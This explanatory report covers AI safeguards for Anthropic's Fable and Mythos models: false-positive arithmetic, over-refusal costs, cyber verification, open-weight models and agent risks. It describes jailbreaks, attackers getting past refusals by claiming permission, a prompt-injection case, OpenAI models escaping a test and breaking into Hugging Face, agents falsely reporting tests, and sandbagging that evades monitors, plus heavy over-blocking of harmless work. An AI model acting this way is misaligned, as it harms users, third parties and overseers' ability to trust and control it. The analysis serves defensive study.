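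| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first category contains activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Some still have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits this because it is so common in real attacks.

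The search for software flaws is split between the two middle categories. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that many models can find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 can find. This rule is hard for a filter to apply because nobody knows which flaws are in the code when a user submits it for review, and the correct category depends on those flaws and on what competing models can do at the time.

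### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. For example, a filter might score requests from 0 to 100, where harmful requests should score at least 80. If the scores were always right, a threshold of 80 would catch every harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 50 also catches harmful requests that the filter scores up to 30 points too low, but it blocks the harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

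The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. In the same example, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points lets through requests that would normally score between 50 and 70, all of which are harmless. A harmful request that would normally score 80 would score 60, so the filter would still block it. At the end of June, Anthropic thought that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had only let through requests within the margin.

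Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin was largest in biology, where the filter initially blocked almost every question. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

Users of Fable 5 could see when these filters had acted, but at launch Anthropic hid its safeguards on requests about building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an outcry, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these safeguards visible. The company also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Mistakes by hidden safeguards are harder to correct because users don't know to report them.

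### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Even an accurate filter makes mostly mistaken blocks if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model handles a billion exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and blocks 0.05% of the others:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | About 500,000 | About 999.5 million | About 1 billion |

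The filter stops 9,500 harmful exchanges and about 500,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches and *f* is its false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Catching more harmful exchanges would hardly change the result. Even if the filter caught all 10,000, less than 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of its level in the example. The example's 0.05% rate is realistic, since Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its cascade with probes flagged that share of real traffic. The other two figures are invented, and real filters may do better or worse.

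Whether 53 mistakes for each harmful exchange stopped is too many depends on what a block does. If a weaker model answers instead, most of the 500,000 people lose little. But if every flag came from a different account and the developer banned every account, about 98% of the banned users would be innocent. Checking the flags by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 17,000 hours.

Several flags on one account are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but mistaken flags weaken this evidence because they cluster on certain accounts. Suppose 1% of the billion exchanges are harmless cybersecurity questions, and all the mistaken blocks fall on them. The filter then blocks 5% of these questions. A security engineer who asks 20 a day would get about one mistaken block a day, and their account would soon look more suspicious than a careful attacker's.

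When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model handed over to a weaker one in fewer than 5% of sessions. The security company CovertSwarm wrote in its article *Claude Fable 5* that most office workers would barely notice this, but "that 5% is the job" for people in security.

### What the blocks cost in practice

Tests by outsiders found large losses in the subjects the safeguards cover. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. The model dropped from second place to 94th. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the set. These are exam questions with known answers, so very few of those refusals can have prevented any harm.

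Diverting a request to a weaker model recovers part of the loss. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The two groups of tasks may not have been equally difficult, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lose.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though a weaker Claude model completed the tasks that Fable's filters diverted. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore seem to lower performance on ordinary technical work by about five percentage points, though some of the difference could be chance.

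### How Fable 5.1 and 5.2 changed the balance

A developer can reduce the number of blocks by training a more accurate filter. But it can also raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through, or permit something it used to forbid. We can't tell from the number of blocks alone which of these happened.

The first large reduction came in August 2026, when Anthropic updated the biology filter for Fable 5. It asked experts for comments, rewrote the filter's list of principles to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, Fable 5 handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. People could now get answers about symptoms and laboratory results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful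 requests and dual-use research, but did not report how often the filter missed them.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic still diverted requests to search for flaws in binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs. Because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers may have only the binary, this rule partly separates the two groups without the need to identify users.

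Fable 5.1 was also better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, which had about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 in early tests across three of Anthropic's products, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. They fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Two successive 60% reductions would leave cybersecurity blocks at 16% of their original level, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same products.

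Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. If this is right, Fable 5.2 is an improvement and not just a more lenient model. Confirming it would require running the same attacks on both versions and comparing what got through. But even after a large reduction, most blocks would still be mistaken. In the example of a billion exchanges, cutting the total number of blocks by 55% without missing any more harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct blocks from just under 2% to about 4%.

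### Checking who is asking

If the wording of a request can't show who sent it, a developer can check the user's identity instead. This separates users into groups with different levels of risk, though it doesn't make the filter any more accurate at classifying text. Suppose that 1 in 100 members of the public who ask for an exploit are criminals, compared with 1 in 10,000 verified security testers who ask for one. The developer could reasonably refuse the first group and help the second, even if both sent the same request.

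Anthropic's main scheme of this kind is the Cyber Verification Program, which it enlarged in October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme offers qualifying security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, and a similar one covers the life sciences. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), says that specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

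A Korean summary of the programme, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), sets out the conditions. The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply for it. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Higher levels require stricter identity and security checks. Every participant must let Anthropic retain their data.

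These conditions deter some defenders. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a service he was responsible for. It found one with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He did not want to wait several business days for a decision, give up his data protections and hand over a passport or identity card, with no guarantee of approval. Instead, he turned to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem, helped him fix it and checked that the repair worked.

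This is one angry customer's account, but it shows a weakness in the four categories. Fixing a known flaw counts as benign and writing an exploit counts as high-risk dual use, yet engineers often have to try the attack to confirm that the flaw is real and that the repair works. This engineer also wanted to know whether published attacks would work against his systems, a request that a filter following Anthropic's rules would block on purpose. He complained that criminals face no such checks because they use models without safeguards.

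Verification also makes accounts more attractive to steal, because anyone who takes over a verified account gets a powerful model with fewer filters, along with the owner's good reputation. In response, Anthropic is requiring users with Defense Access to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies the key can use it too. Even perfect login security would not stop a verified employee from misusing the model.

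Access has also depended on nationality. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. A hospital or power company elsewhere may need the same protection, but it has to wait for US officials to agree.

Another option is to restrict what people can do with the model, so that it matters less who they are. Anthropic sells a product called Claude Security, which scans a customer's code, suggests repairs for a person to review and tracks whether anyone has made them. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining the Cyber Verification Program, as Pogorelec notes. They get help with finding and fixing flaws, but can't have an open-ended conversation about exploiting them. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a customer might scan code that other people also use,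 and Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a description of a flaw.

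## Which harms, models and uses the protection reaches

Developers have put most of their effort into a few subjects, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks, and into models that run on their own servers. Success there doesn't automatically carry over to other harms or to models run elsewhere. Davies says that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes to get the same model to help with other kinds of harm.

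### Harms outside the guarded subjects

Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment. Some filters cover only the subject their developer built them for, so a filter for dangerous virology won't catch fraud. The UK AI Security Institute says a subject with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block more of it without losing anything useful. Protection also varies within a subject, and the institute's testers found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

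Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, tested five language models on a wider range of harms, including self-harm, violence, extremism and leaks of private data. They scored each model from 0 to 100, where a higher score means safer behaviour:

| Model | Standard safety tests | Known jailbreaks | Tests in 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 54 | 78 |
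| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 41 | 67 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80 | 33 | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 46 | 46 |

Every model scored at least 20 points lower against jailbreaks than on the standard tests. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the standard tests but second against jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 scored 97 against attacks that combined pictures with text, although those attacks may have been easier to resist. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores are now more useful for showing why a model shouldn't be judged by one kind of test.

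### Abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever asks for it, so a developer can refuse to produce it without knowing the user's identity or purpose. Not knowing these is the main difficulty with dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The filter still has to let survivors, therapists and police discuss abuse, but the line between acceptable and prohibited output is much clearer than in those subjects.

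Even so, the amount of this material is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, recorded over 8,000 instances of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the previous year, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases Child Safety Blueprint to fight AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Criminals also use language models to write convincing grooming messages. The charity's count covers whatever people found, regardless of which model produced it, and much of it could have come from models with no filters. The count therefore doesn't measure how often any company's safeguards fail.

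AI also weakens the fingerprint matching that online platforms have long used to catch abuse images. Matching compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Platforms therefore need classifiers that recognise new material, but these make more mistakes than matching does.

OpenAI published a plan for dealing with the problem in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) lists three priorities: updating laws to cover AI-generated and altered images, improving companies' reports to investigators, and building safeguards into AI systems. In *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, OpenAI says its work with police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, has shown where the industry needs stronger shared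 standards.

The first two priorities would help even when the offender used another company's model. In that respect the plan resembles how banks handle fraud, where blocking payments is one part of a system that also includes investigation and prosecution. But these are proposals, and OpenAI can't impose them on people who run other models.

### Self-harm in long conversations

When a user is at risk of self-harm, blocking the conversation may make things worse, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets an error message may stop looking for help. Banning the account would be pointless or cruel. The model has to answer well, which depends more on alignment training than on filters.

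The danger may also build up over many messages that look harmless one at a time. A user might mention sleeping badly, then a quarrel with a friend, and weeks later write that nobody else understands them. Suppose a filter blocks any exchange it rates as at least 50% likely to be harmful, and it rates each of these at 2%. It would block none of them, and averaging the ratings over the whole conversation would still give 2%. To detect the danger, a system would have to track how the conversation changes over time.

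ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe*, which sets out OpenAI's position, likewise traces many of the risks to "context, interaction, and duration of use" rather than to individual pieces of content. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reported Cisco's finding in November 2025 that deliberate attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts against open-weight models. The attackers were not people in distress, but the result suggests that single-message tests can make a model look safer than it is.

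According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than one in three UK citizens have turned to AI for company or emotional support. If a million people each discussed a crisis with a model and it handled 99.9% of those conversations well, it would still fail a thousand people.

According to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards for Teens Amid Growing Scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI has changed how its models should treat users under 18, following reports that several teenagers allegedly died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. OpenAI also backs the proposed Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would give parents more tools. Claude Fable 5 had problems with some conversations about self-harm in 2026, which showed that a new model doesn't always improve on the last. Anthropic fixed these mostly by changing the instructions in its own app, so businesses that build other products on the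 model don't automatically get the fix.

In one way, self-harm is easier to manage than weapons, because users in distress are not trying to defeat the safeguards and a developer can measure how often the model answers badly. Deciding what failure rate is tolerable is much harder, because a failure could contribute to a death.

### Models that anyone can download

An attacker who meets strong safeguards can switch to a provider whose model takes far less time to break. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, where they control all the software around it and can leave out the filters. Basic techniques can undo the model's refusal training at little cost. The developer can't ban that user, repair the copy or take it back.

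Many open-weight models barely need altering to help with harmful tasks. When SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that when British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, it helped with attacks without refusing, though it was much less skilled at them than the leading American models.

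A developer can take some precautions before releasing the weights. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access after judging that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to repair a few flaws, but not to prepare a country's hospitals and power companies. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without much harm to useful abilities, but it is unclear how precisely developers can target the removal. Precise targeting would be especially hard in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

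Separate filters exist for open-weight models. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It could help a business keep its chatbot within those rules, but an attacker would not install it.

Open weights also benefit defenders, who can run the models privately and adapt them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this advantage, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

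### How much time filters buy

Safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability out of attackers' hands only until an open-weight model has it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

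The gap appears wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

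The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

If these gaps persist, even perfect safeguards on every closed model would delay free access to a new ability by only about three to ten months. Current cybersecurity estimates fall in the middle of that range. Real safeguards provide a shorter delay because some attackers get through before open-weight models catch up. Once an open-weight model has the ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in a closed model adds little danger.

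This has already happened with the level of hacking skill that alarmed the US government in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks. Moonshot had released Kimi's weights less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anyone can now download a model with roughly the skill that the government wanted to keep from all foreign nationals, though running a model this large takes expensive hardware or a rented server.

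AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two newer closed models on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027.

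Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and fix flaws, but the fixes have to reach users quickly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that users hadn't yet received, at about $1,000 each.

In October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws came to light, which some people called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to reconsider how dangerous those models are. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still found some reassurance in reports that emergency security teams were under strain, because the strain meant people were working to repair the flaws. Attackers and defenders are both speeding up, so the length of the gap alone doesn't show whether defenders have enough time.

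### What attackers' own logs contain

Filters on closed models still matter despite the availability of open-weight models, because many criminals still prefer closed ones. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published a study of chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had mostly used closed models, through products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

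Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that the safeguards gave little protection. The attackers usually said they had permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks for disguising requests.

One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for knocking websites offline. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic version. By then the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which could be used to flood websites with traffic. In another case the model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the sender made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

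Some refusals held. Models repeatedly asked one apparent novice for proof of authorisation, and one model refused to change or delete anything on a company's live systems. But a refusal didn't always stop the attack. When a model declined to look for flaws in applications on the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which went on to copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

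Skill still made a large difference. Novices produced tools that worked poorly and couldn't repair them, while experts built systems that could run a break-in from start to finish. This suggests that safeguards matter most for people in the middle, who know what they want but need the model to do the engineering. One such operator used AI-built software on a list of 9,180 internet hosts and seems to have collected data from 54 of them.

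The logs can't provide a success rate, because they come from people careless enough to expose them, and anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. Talos also found researchers who appeared to have real permission, including one who documented more than 40 flaws for a company's private bounty programme. A model that rejected every claim of permission would have stopped that work too. Even so, the logs are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary criminals lack the skill to get past safeguards, since many of them, at least in cybersecurity, didn't need any skill to do it.

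### When the output is an action

Many of these attackers used models as agents. In one operation, a model ran more than 500 commands itself. An action is harder to judge than an answer because its harm depends on circumstances that the text may not mention. A command to delete a folder is harmless on a test machine but could be disastrous on a hospital's server. A payment instruction looks the same whether the account belongs to a supplier or a thief. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets, so misjudging an action can be expensive.

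Harm can also be spread over many actions. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit whose agents carried out successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that any model refused. No agent's task looked like a complete attack, so a filter that checked each task separately would have found little to block.

In a prompt injection attack, the user has done nothing wrong. An input filter that checks only the user's request will let it through, and banning the account would punish the victim. If an agent is summarising an email that contains an instruction to forward private documents, the developer can catch the attack only by checking what the agent reads or what it is about to do.

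Restricting what an agent can reach, as Willison prefers, works even if nobody recognises the attack. But people use agents to act for them, and every permission a company removes for safety leaves a task that an employee has to do by hand.

### Harm that nobody requested

A model can cause harm that neither the user nor an outsider asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the incident as evidence that AI can carry out a complete cyberattack by itself. Talos notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they work in normal use. A filter for forbidden subjects would have been poorly suited to the problem anyway, because the testers had a legitimate reason to ask for hacking and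 the harm came from the models hacking systems outside the test.

Deception is even harder for such a filter to catch. If an agent falsely reports that it tested a program, the report contains nothing about weapons or malware. A monitor would have to compare the agent's claims with what it did, and its actions with what the user authorised.

Developers can also test for deception before release, but a model that hides its capabilities might pass the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, though as of December 2025 it had not found any doing so unprompted. In small models, probes trained to detect deliberate underperformance worked well on both easy and hard tasks. When a larger model did a more complex task as an agent, the probe became less accurate, and so did a monitor that read the model's answers and reasoning, possibly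 because monitors struggle to tell deliberate failures from genuine mistakes, which models make more often on harder tasks.
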